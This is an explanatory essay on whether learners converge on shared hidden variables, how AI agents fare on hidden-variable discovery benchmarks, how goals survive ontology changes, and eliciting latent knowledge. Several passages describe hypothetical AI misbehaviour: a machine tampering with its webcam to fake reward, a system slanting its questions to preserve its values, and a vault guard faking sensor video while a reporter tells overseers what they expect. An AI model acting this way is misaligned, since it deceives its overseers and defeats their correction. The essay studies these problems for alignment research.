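Few-to-one matching may be the best we can expect in many natural cases. For example, two learners might each summarize a long random walk, a path that moves one step up or down at random. One might remember its height at the midpoint, then at the quarter points, and so on, while the other divides the path at slightly different places. Their heights won't correspond exactly, but a few from one set give a good estimate of any in the other. A picture of a tree raises a related difficulty. The tree's overall shape and the shape of one branch are different concepts, but their scales are close enough that information about one helps fill in the other. Eisenstat admits that the known examples of almost perfect condensation are rather artificial, and would like better ones.

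### Do trained networks converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that learners usually converge on the same concepts. Tests in 2026 have considerably weakened the case for the hypothesis.

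To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one a set of images and the other their captions, then score how closely the two models agree on which items are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger networks raise these scores even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which creates chance correlations when there are few items. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs.

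Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. They repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers on each shuffled set, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities across all items. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure, of local agreement, is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but they found no such agreement on the distances between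 them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because the local measure uses only which items are related, whereas the global ones also depend on distances. They built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It takes each model's shortest network of links joining all the items, then measures the share of links that two models have in common. This share generally rose with capability, much as shared neighbours did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs, so the agreement isn't only local.

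They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut a link's weight to 37%, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. When a 1% disagreement had the same effect, they fell to under 6%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, and 1% is a demanding standard for two networks trained on different kinds of data. The rise with capability also flattened out, which is more informative than the drop in scores.

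Other results suggest that what converges may be fairly shallow. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that even the original paper found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity between trained models must come from their common architecture.

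It is also unclear why the remaining agreement exists. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists two proposed reasons: training favours simple representations, and fewer representations can serve many tasks at once than can serve one. Wentworth and Lorell offer a third, which they present as an intuition and don't prove. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what is redundant. When a natural latent exists, it is both. Most of the networks in these tests also learned from pictures and text that people made, so their agreement may reflect human habits of description as much as the structure of the world.

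According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have largely left open whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge, so there is little evidence so far about systems that act.

Even a perfect score on these measures wouldn't show that two networks have the same variables. If one network represented students by verbal and numerical ability, and another by all-round ability and a leaning towards words, every distance between students would be the same in both. The networks would agree on all neighbours and links but share no variables. The measures can also miss variables that two networks share. If one network stores a temperature and another stores its cube, each is a function of the other, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires, but the distances don't match. A better test of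 the theorem would start with something revealed by each of two separate sets of observations, such as the colour of a bike in two halves of a photo, and check whether its value can be read from each network.

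## How well do current AI systems find hidden variables?

To check whether an AI system has found the right hidden variables, researchers have to know what those variables are, so most tests use worlds the researchers simulated themselves. Comparing two networks isn't enough, because they can agree and both be wrong.

### Eighty worlds with unknown structure

Physicists call the trial form of a model an "ansatz". It specifies which quantities the model contains, which of them are hidden, how they interact and how instruments measure them. Most benchmarks for automated discovery supply this form in advance. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) tested nine language models as agents that can run experiments, in 80 worlds where they have to construct the form themselves.

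One of these worlds contains two populations of organisms. The agent can measure both over time and set the rate at which nutrients arrive. Its instructions don't reveal that there are two hidden resources. Each population grows on one resource and depletes the other, so the populations compete only through the resources. The agent has 243 units to spend on experiments:

| Experiment | Price |
|---|---|
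| Standard run | 2 |
| Run with chosen starting populations | 3 |
| Sudden change to one population | 6 |
| One population held fixed for a while | 8 |
| Run with a different nutrient rate | 10 |
| Wider starting range, up to three times as long | 14 |
| Assay of a hidden variable | 15 |

An assay gives the exact value of one hidden variable at one moment of the latest run. If the agent asks about a third hidden variable in a world that has two, it gets nothing back. The agent can therefore also buy assays to find out how many hidden variables there are, a service no real laboratory sells.

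The agent writes each hypothesis as a short program that lists the variables, marks some as latent and gives an equation for each. The benchmark's software then fits the coefficients. Every world is a program in the same language, so the agent can always express the correct hypothesis. The budget is two and a half to four times the amount needed for a set of experiments that would be enough to fit the true program.

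Ji and colleagues score only the last program an agent submits, and only on experiments the agent never saw. Some of these experiments start outside the usual range, some include interventions that were unavailable to the agent, and some run several times longer than normal. In a world without randomness, the agent succeeds if its average error on the worst of these three groups is less than a tenth of the world's variation.

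GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while nine older statistical and neural methods solved 14 between them.

### What hiding a variable costs

Agents did much worse in worlds with latents. Among deterministic worlds that change over time, they succeeded in 71% of attempts when there were no latents and 23% when there were some. With two or three latents, the figure was 12%. (These figures leave out networks of interacting nodes, which have no latents but are hard for other reasons.)

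It would be easy to blame the latents for the whole gap, but the two groups of worlds also differ in kind. Combining Ji and colleagues' results by type of world gives these success counts:

| Type of world | With latents | Without latents |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback, or quantities spread over space | 24 of 27 | 95 of 117 |
| Other differential equations and step-by-step rules | 19 of 162 | 1 of 18 |

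Agents did well on worlds of the first type and badly on worlds of the second, whether or not the worlds had latents. Most worlds without latents are of the first type, and most worlds with latents are of the second. Only two worlds of the second type have no latents, so the table can't show how much latents matter in that type.

Ji and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they reran four of the agents on the 18 worlds of the second type that have latents. The only change was an extra channel that recorded each latent. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8, so hiding the latents does make the task harder. But the agents still failed in 55 attempts when they could observe every variable.

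Attempts that ended with the right number of latents succeeded no more often than the rest. The nine agents made 162 attempts on those 18 worlds in their original form, and in 76 of them the agent asked for a latent beyond the last one. The final program had the right number of latents in 69 attempts. Eight of those succeeded (12%), as did 11 of the other 93 (12%).

More often the agents had the wrong equations. In one network of twelve nodes, all visible, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all 16 connections. GPT-6 Astra wrote equations in which one node's influence on another levels off as the difference between them grows, and it solved the world. DeepSeek assumed the influence grows in proportion to the difference, and its error was ten times as large.

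When the agents failed, they usually had enough data to succeed. For each of the 490 failed attempts across all 80 worlds, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program to the data from the agent's experiments. The fitted program passed the hidden tests in 268 cases, and in another 180 when the fitting started from the true coefficients. A lack of identifiability could therefore explain at most 42 failures, or 9%.

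### Latents that explain the wrong thing

Some worlds include channels that carry only noise, or a delayed or distorted copy of another signal. These channels don't count toward the score, and the instructions warn that they may exist. Still, 115 of 127 final programs for these worlds included predictions for at least one of them. In one world with two populations, the third channel was a delayed copy of the second. DeepSeek submitted four programs for that world, and every latent in them was used to reproduce the copy rather than to represent a resource.

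A good fit to the purchased data is a poor reason to keep a revision. DeepSeek's last program in that world had 76% less error on those data than its first, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revision had removed a term that kept one population stable, so the population grew without limit once it passed a certain size. In the purchased data, it had never reached that size at the low nutrient rates where the danger of runaway growth was greatest. Across all agents, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one in 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission. The fitting software reported only the error on purchased data, with no penalty for complexity, so agents that wanted a better test had to hold back some experiments themselves.

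### Good predictions with a different set of latents

Of the 230 final programs that passed the hidden tests, only six had the same terms as the true program, and 25 had a different number of latents than it did. Ji and colleagues ignored latents that had no effect on a scored channel, so such latents can't explain the 25 mismatches.

This can happen in at least two ways. A program can leave out a latent with a small effect, because the test allows some error. It can also replace a latent with a formula. For example, if a hidden resource adjusts almost instantly to the size of a population, the program can calculate the resource from the population's size, much as one can calculate specific gravity from weight and volume.

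So a program can predict well under new interventions and over much longer runs without having the same hidden variables as the world. About one in nine successful programs had the wrong number of latents, and a program with the right number can still have the wrong relations. GPT-6 Astra solved the two-resource world with a program that had the correct two latents but was wrong about which population depletes which resource. Programs that passed were still more likely to have the right pattern of dependences between variables (77%, compared with 43% of those that failed).

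### Worlds with hidden particles

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents in 22 worlds of moving particles with unfamiliar laws. Some worlds contain invisible particles that affect the visible ones, as dark matter does, and the agent gets no hint that they exist. The agent releases test particles, observes their noisy tracks and, after up to 16 rounds, submits a law in code and an explanation in words. It passes only if the law's mean squared error is below a tenth of the variance of the tracks and a language model following an expert's marking scheme gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

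Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as dark matter, three species of particle or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in that law.

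Some of these failures could be due to the benchmark, if no permitted experiment can reveal the answer. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) checked the 11 public worlds for this problem. In the dark-matter world, no model averaged more than 0.56 for its explanations. Experiments there can distinguish the number of hidden particles from the strength of their effect, so the low scores reflect the agents' ability. In the world with an extra dimension, only 5 of 65 permitted experimental designs could determine the dimension's size, so an agent needs to choose its experiments well.

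Two other worlds are scored unfairly, because full marks require the agent to name a particular mathematical operator instead of an ordinary power law, and no permitted experiment can distinguish the two. In these worlds, all 15 sets of results with accurate predictions failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the experiments can determine the right explanation.

Researchers have since built better agents for DiscoverPhysics. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains six competing causal models. It chooses experiments for which the models predict different results, then revises each model where its prediction failed. A revision can add or remove a hidden variable. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiCompass, which records every hypothesis in a tree along with the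 evidence for and against it. The table compares each method with a simpler agent that uses the same language model. The simpler agents differ between the two papers, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Method and language model | Prediction error, simple agent → new method | Explanation score, simple agent → new method |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSCM, GPT-5.5 | 0.028 → 0.0003 | 0.52 → 0.75 |
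| EpiCompass, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.121 → 0.012 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| EpiCompass, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 118 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.42 |

EpiCompass reduced one model's prediction error by a factor of 300 but left its explanations almost unchanged. EvoSCM improved both predictions and explanations, and raised the share of worlds passed on a single attempt from 7% to 56%. Its explanation score fell back to 0.48 when Zhao and colleagues replaced the causal models with free text, and to 0.47 when they chose experiments at random. Neither change isolates the effect of letting the system add hidden variables.

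### Orbits without gravity

The agents in these benchmarks write their variables down, but a network trained only to predict does not, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the paths of planets. Kepler described such paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. The force is a latent variable here because the model's data contain only the paths.

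Vafa and colleagues used a test called an inductive bias probe, in which they give the model a small amount of new information and examine how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in terms of forces. This model did not, although it predicted the paths very accurately. When they had it predict the forces themselves and searched for a formula that fitted its answers, the resulting law of gravity was nonsensical. The probe results matter in practice because models that do better on the probe also do better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same mechanics.

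*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) explains the model's failure in terms of inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training build in before it sees any data. It notes that forces did not emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on up to 20 billion tokens (the units of data a model reads).

### Reward without accurate dynamics

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether a world model used for control needs the right hidden variables more than a passive predictor does. They used a measure called latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the beginning of a recorded episode as a latent state, then predicts later latent states from the recorded actions alone. They compare each predicted state with the latent state the model produces when it sees the observations up to that step. LRC is the R² between the two over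 1,000 episodes, and a faithful model scores 100% at every step.

If a model encoded everything as the same latent state, that state would be easy to predict, so the researchers also trained small networks to estimate the true positions and velocities from the model's latent state.

They tested three designs. DreamerV3 learns from reward and by reconstructing its observations, TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstruction, and LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states and plans afterwards. The tasks were to control a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a jointed arm. These are results for the pole on the cart:

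| Model and input | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 got almost as much reward from images as from the true state, although its latent predictions from images were nearly useless after 30 steps. Training on reward had also given it a policy and estimates of future reward, which made up for the poor latent dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts and planned with the latent dynamics alone, reward fell sharply for the image-based versions on the pendulum and the cart. LeWM, by contrast, predicted well over 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that, so its predictions were not enough for a plan.

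For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC was only −0.11.

In these tasks, velocity is a hidden variable for a model that sees only images, because a single image doesn't show it. The models have to infer it from successive frames, and most inferred velocity less accurately than position. Adding the true velocities greatly improved the latent predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM at 10 steps, but not DreamerV3's.

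Models can also fail when no information is missing. In another test, the models received the full state after a reversible nonlinear scrambling. LeWM handled one layer of scrambling but failed the task with two.

All three tasks are simple and deterministic. The results show that control can succeed without an accurate model, but not that every world model has these faults.

### Do simulated worlds tell us about open-ended science?

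Somebody wrote the correct answer for each simulated world, which limits what an agent's success there can show. In Unsatz, the true program always uses a vocabulary that the agent already has. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that an agent could invent general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit with concepts outside Le Verrier's vocabulary of planets and forces. Wiemann and colleagues similarly acknowledge that DiscoverPhysics uses human-designed worlds with few particles and only simple noise.

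Failure is also hard to interpret, because these benchmarks deliberately limit the use of background knowledge. DiscoverPhysics changes the laws of physics, and in most of its domains Unsatz discards any world whose equations match one of 300 named laws. In practice, a biologist who suspects a hidden cause can usually start with a list of known proteins, which a language model has also read about. The scores may therefore understate what AI systems can do in a well-studied field and be a better guide to their performance in fields where nobody has named the relevant variables yet.

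Agents in these benchmarks are also told that there is something to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead put 12 language models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and asked them only to explore and report what they learned. Fourteen of the 15 scenes had one altered law. In one, an unseen force pushes a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. To predict the ball's motion, a model has to assume something like a hidden timer. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again, abandoned its planned experiment and worked out the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

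GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the altered law, with adequate evidence, in 16.7% of its attempts. The other 11 models never did. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty is noticing that the laws might be altered. Allowing more turns didn't help, because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40, whether the limit was 100 or 500.

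In the remaining scene, which had ordinary physics, 13 of 36 reports either claimed an altered law that didn't exist or gave an unsupported explanation of what happened. Open-ended research has no answer key to check such reports against.

Some evidence suggests that models that score well in simulated worlds also do well on real-world tasks. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations have hidden traits, such as aggression. The models' overall scores correlated with their results on real-world forecasting leaderboards, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But each comparison used only four to six models, and forecasting is a different skill from finding hidden variables. For example, GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities in the game but ranked the civilisations' traits slightly worse than chance.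 The questions also named the traits, so the models didn't have to think of them.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) is closer to laboratory practice. An agent develops an analysis on simulated data in the format that particle physicists use. The evaluators then freeze the analysis, rerun it on sealed datasets with different hidden values and different detector behaviour, and compare the results with both the true values and an expert's analysis. This would catch an analysis that works only on the data the agent has seen. The evaluators still decide in advance which quantities are hidden, so the test measures how well an agent estimates them, not whether it would have thought to introduce them.

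## What happens to an AI's goals when its variables change?

When an AI system replaces its hidden variables, its goal may still be defined in terms of the old ones. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same things in the world when the system's ontology changes or differs from its designers'. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called such a change an ontological crisis, because the system can't plan until its goal is defined in the new model.

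The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Its world model treats atoms as basic objects with type numbers, and carbon is type 6. Its goal defines the amount of diamond as the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The machine then learns nuclear physics and adopts a model that contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 objects. By that definition, every possible future now contains zero diamonds, so the goal gives the machine no reason to prefer one action to another.

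A machine that can only model the world as made of basic atoms would explain the results of quantum experiments by concluding that its universe contains an enormous computer, built from basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what its webcam shows. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, though it is not obvious how it would act as a result.

The commonsense answer is for the machine to identify carbon atoms with nuclei of six protons and their electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a general rule for it as an open problem. A system would also have to rebind its goal if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which will probably happen much sooner than the discovery of new physics.

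### Goals defined by sensor readings

A goal defined by sensor readings never needs translating when a system's world model changes, because the readings keep the same format. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids ontological crises this way by maximising the values on a reward channel. But if programmers want diamonds and build a machine that maximises pictures of diamonds, it could seize control of its webcam and feed it pictures. Better sensors would make this harder, but the goal would still reward pictures of diamonds. De Blanc rejects sensor-based goals because any reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the system may manipulate it.

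An unsigned comment below the Arbital entry makes a better case for starting from observations. A system could learn what "diamond" means from its experience of language and the world, and use the same process to find diamonds again after its model of physics changes. The commenter therefore thinks the problem Arbital describes arises only because the goal is written directly in terms of the model's basic objects, though getting a system to care about the outside world is still difficult. Learning the word from experience would probably work for ordinary diamonds, but it is less clear how the system would treat cases that nobody had in mind when they used the word.

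### When an old variable has parts, rivals or no referent

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of different difficulty. How an AI should handle a goal depends on what happened to the old variable.

The easiest case is refinement, where the variable turns out to consist of parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It argues that, by default, anyone who valued something should value what that thing consists of in the same way. Warm water is still warm, so the species has lost nothing. But someone who stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent, so designers who want a system to follow this rule have to build it in.

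A variable can also split into several successors. Suppose the species had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing. On learning that they differ, it could keep valuing both or decide that only fireplaces had ever mattered. The diamond machine faces a similar choice once it learns about neutrons, because carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The number of atoms and their mass also stop being equivalent measures of diamond. A given supply of protons and neutrons makes about 17% more atoms of carbon-12 than of carbon-14, so a machine that maximises the number of atoms should avoid carbon-14, while one that maximises mass has no such reason to. Arbital compares the machine's choice with asking whether chimpanzees are persons. They have some parts of a human mind and lack others, and someone could know every fact about their brains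 and still not know how much to care about them.

Merging variables can also make a goal ambiguous. Suppose a conservation system values every species equally and then learns that two of its fish species are the males and females of a single species. The system could keep its old priorities by counting that species twice, or it could count it once and treat all species equally, as its designers presumably intended.

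Sometimes the variable refers to nothing. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system that has to locate the sister of someone who has no sister. It should presumably stop and say so. The problem is harder when other values depend on the thing that turns out not to exist. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, imagines people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they could keep those values without the explanation, drop every value they had explained that way, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks they might not trust their own first reaction. People usually have more than one reason for their values. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith and goes on helping the poor for other reasons.

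### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is, from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same actions and sensor readings. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state r. The new utility is then the average of the old one:

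U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) U_old(r).

To find φ, the method also uses a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in reverse and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one model gives a low probability to outcomes that are likely under the other, and it minimises the sum of these divergences.

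De Blanc tested this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The robot can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the new corridor's ends with the old ones and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. In the table, the first goal is de Blanc's, and the other two show what the same map does to different goals.

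| New cell | Old cell | Stand at the right end | Stand in old cell 2 | One point per cell to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

De Blanc's goal stays intact, although he allows that, at a stretch, the robot might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. The last goal changes more, because every step to the right used to be worth one point and the two middle steps are now worth half a point each. Someone who wanted all steps to count equally could have set them at 0.75 points each, or kept them at one point and let the total rise to four. The map gives no basis for choosing between these options, because it depends only on how well the models predict each other.

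Even the best map predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. If the robot moves right from new cell 3, it is certain to reach cell 4. But if we translate its position into the old model and back using de Blanc's figures, cell 4 gets a probability of only 36% and the right end gets 50%.

The method can reverse a goal. Suppose both models include a sealed room whose occupant is either comfortable or in pain, and nothing the robot does or sees depends on which. A map that matches comfort with comfort gets the same score as one that matches comfort with pain. De Blanc requires the result not to depend on how the states are labelled, so their names can't be used to choose between the maps. His search also found several local optima, so the translated goal may depend on where the search starts. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it is impractical for large models, and hoped that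 others would find better ones.

### The pointers problem

The corridor example assumes that someone has written the goal down in the old model. Usually the goal is in people's heads and refers to hidden variables in their own models. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people value things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latents they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the true values of these latents, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether the friend is.

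Wentworth models a person as choosing actions that maximise the expected value of u(Z), where Z stands for latent variables in the person's own world model. To help that person, an AI system has to determine what Z corresponds to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means. This is the pointers problem. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, that model may not contain the variables that u depends on.

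Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and the person ranks the worlds with mass graves in the news low. In other worlds, the killings happen but don't appear in the pictures. The system concludes that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

An AI system's model may lack a variable for something that exists in the world. Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system that models each problem separately might treat patients better than a doctor could and still have no variable for depression. Adopting the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured would be a mistake, and using the cruder human model would make the system's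 treatments worse.

Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should fail gracefully rather than act on the best of the bad ones. He proposes that an AI system should pursue people's values using models that people believe track what they care about. For example, a patient can trust a psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The system should aim for estimates that match the truth, because if it aimed to match people's estimates, it could succeed by fooling them. This seems like the right target, but the proposal depends on people's judgement about which systems to trust, and a persuasive system could win that trust without deserving it.

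### Tying goals to natural latents

The theorem in *Natural Latents* provides a more reliable way to translate goals between models. A goal that depends only on natural latents would still have a definite value in a new model that made the same predictions about the relevant observables. Whether a stone is diamond is plausibly a natural latent, because tests of either half would reveal it, and the discovery of nuclei didn't change the results of those tests.

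But people often change their ontology because the old one made bad predictions. An atomic model without nuclei could agree with nuclear physics about hardness but not about radioactive decay. Even where the models agree and a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that the old variable can be worked out from the new model. That is most useful when the new model refines the old one, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should care about carbon-14.

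There is more doubt about the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and teacups but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubts that honesty would make sense to a superintelligent system. People don't call an ant trap dishonest, because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants, and such a system might regard people the same way. Another commenter replies that the word "honesty" includes a judgement that the behaviour is good. If so, two minds could agree on every fact about a conversation and still disagree about whether it was honest.

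### Keeping several interpretations

A system could instead keep several interpretations of its goal and act cautiously when they disagree. Suppose the diamond machine can't tell whether carbon-14 counts. One plan would make 100 tonnes of diamond from carbon-14, and another would make 45 tonnes from carbon-12, which counts under either interpretation. If both interpretations are equally likely, the first plan is worth 50 tonnes on average and the second 45. A machine that compares averages would choose the first plan and might make no diamond that counts, while one that compares worst cases would choose the second. Arbital recommends that the machine ask its programmers when interpretations favour different plans, and it could carry out the carbon-12 plan while it waits.

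Some current systems can represent this kind of uncertainty. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent keeps a written description of its beliefs about which objects exist, along with candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses, and combines this with probabilities and a program that predicts what will happen. However, its task is to find a goal that the game already has, not to preserve a goal through a change of ontology.

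Caution protects only against interpretations that the system has considered. If the right one is missing, a bad plan may look good under all the others. Considering more interpretations reduces this risk, but a system that compares worst cases may then find that every plan is terrible under some interpretation, and do nothing. Doing nothing would be acceptable for a diamond machine but not for a system that runs a power grid.

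### Asking people

A system that asks its programmers about a change in its ontology must first identify them in its new model. If it defined programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, it could no longer identify them or diamonds once its model stopped treating carbon atoms as basic. Programmers may be easier to identify again than diamonds, because a description such as "the agents that caused this system's code" doesn't mention atoms.

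The system may also have reasons to influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that if a system updates its values while it works, its current values affect how it carries out the update, and most values are better served if the system keeps them. A diamond machine with a large stock of carbon-14 might word its question so that people say carbon-14 counts. Arbital suggests that the machine should treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past. People's answers would then be evidence about that fact, and the machine would gain nothing by distorting them. But Arbital lists this as something for researchers to prove, and nobody can yet assume that a trained system would reason this way.

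People also have to understand the question, and they may have no word for the new variable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) says that the difficulty of getting honest reports from AI systems arises specifically when a variable is latent for the developers. Asking people works best if the system's representation changes slowly, or if routine updates don't change its higher-level concepts, so that programmers can review each change before the system acts on it.

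### Have existing systems had this problem?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a deployed system whose goal lost its meaning because the system revised its own ontology. In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that this was not yet a practical problem, because programmers could still control changes to a system's model by hand.

Systems now revise their models with less help, but researchers usually hold the goal fixed when they test this. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) retrains a world model during use, after a change in how actions affect the environment, while the possible states, observations and score stay the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) assumes that the agent's mission is the same before and after something new appears. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) includes model revision as a separate capability and gives the shift from Newton's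 mechanics to relativity as an example. These designs are sensible for studying adaptation, but they leave out the step where a goal could stop matching the model's variables, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that goals would survive.

The closest practical failure involves robots that learn a reward function from people. According to *GIFT* (2026), such a function may respond unpredictably to objects absent from its training, because it has picked up correlations in the training scenes. *GIFT* proposes basing the reward on the person's high-level intent. The robot's surroundings have changed here and its ontology may not have, but as with a change of ontology, a goal that people specified for familiar things has to apply to unfamiliar ones.

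A more mundane version could happen whenever engineers retrain a model. LeJEPA, for example, recovers the world's latents only up to a rotation. Suppose engineers find the direction in a robot's latent space that tracks a knife, and penalise movement in that direction. After retraining, the same direction might track a cup, so the robot would protect the cup and move the knife freely. The engineers could use labelled examples to find the knife's new direction, but only if they realised the latents had changed.

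## Can an AI be made to report what its variables represent?

Engineers who want to find the variable that represents a knife in a robot's latent space can label some scenes by whether they contain a knife, then look for a variable that matches the labels. But they can't label scenes when they don't know what happened, and those are often the ones they most want to ask about. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what its world model represents, including facts that its overseers cannot see.

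### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering determines what the camera shows.

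Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope it also answers correctly in scenes they can't follow.

At least two reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's latent variables. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and gives the answer a person would reach from them.

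| Scene | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond on its stand | In the vault | In the vault |
| Open theft | Thief carries the diamond away | Gone | Gone |
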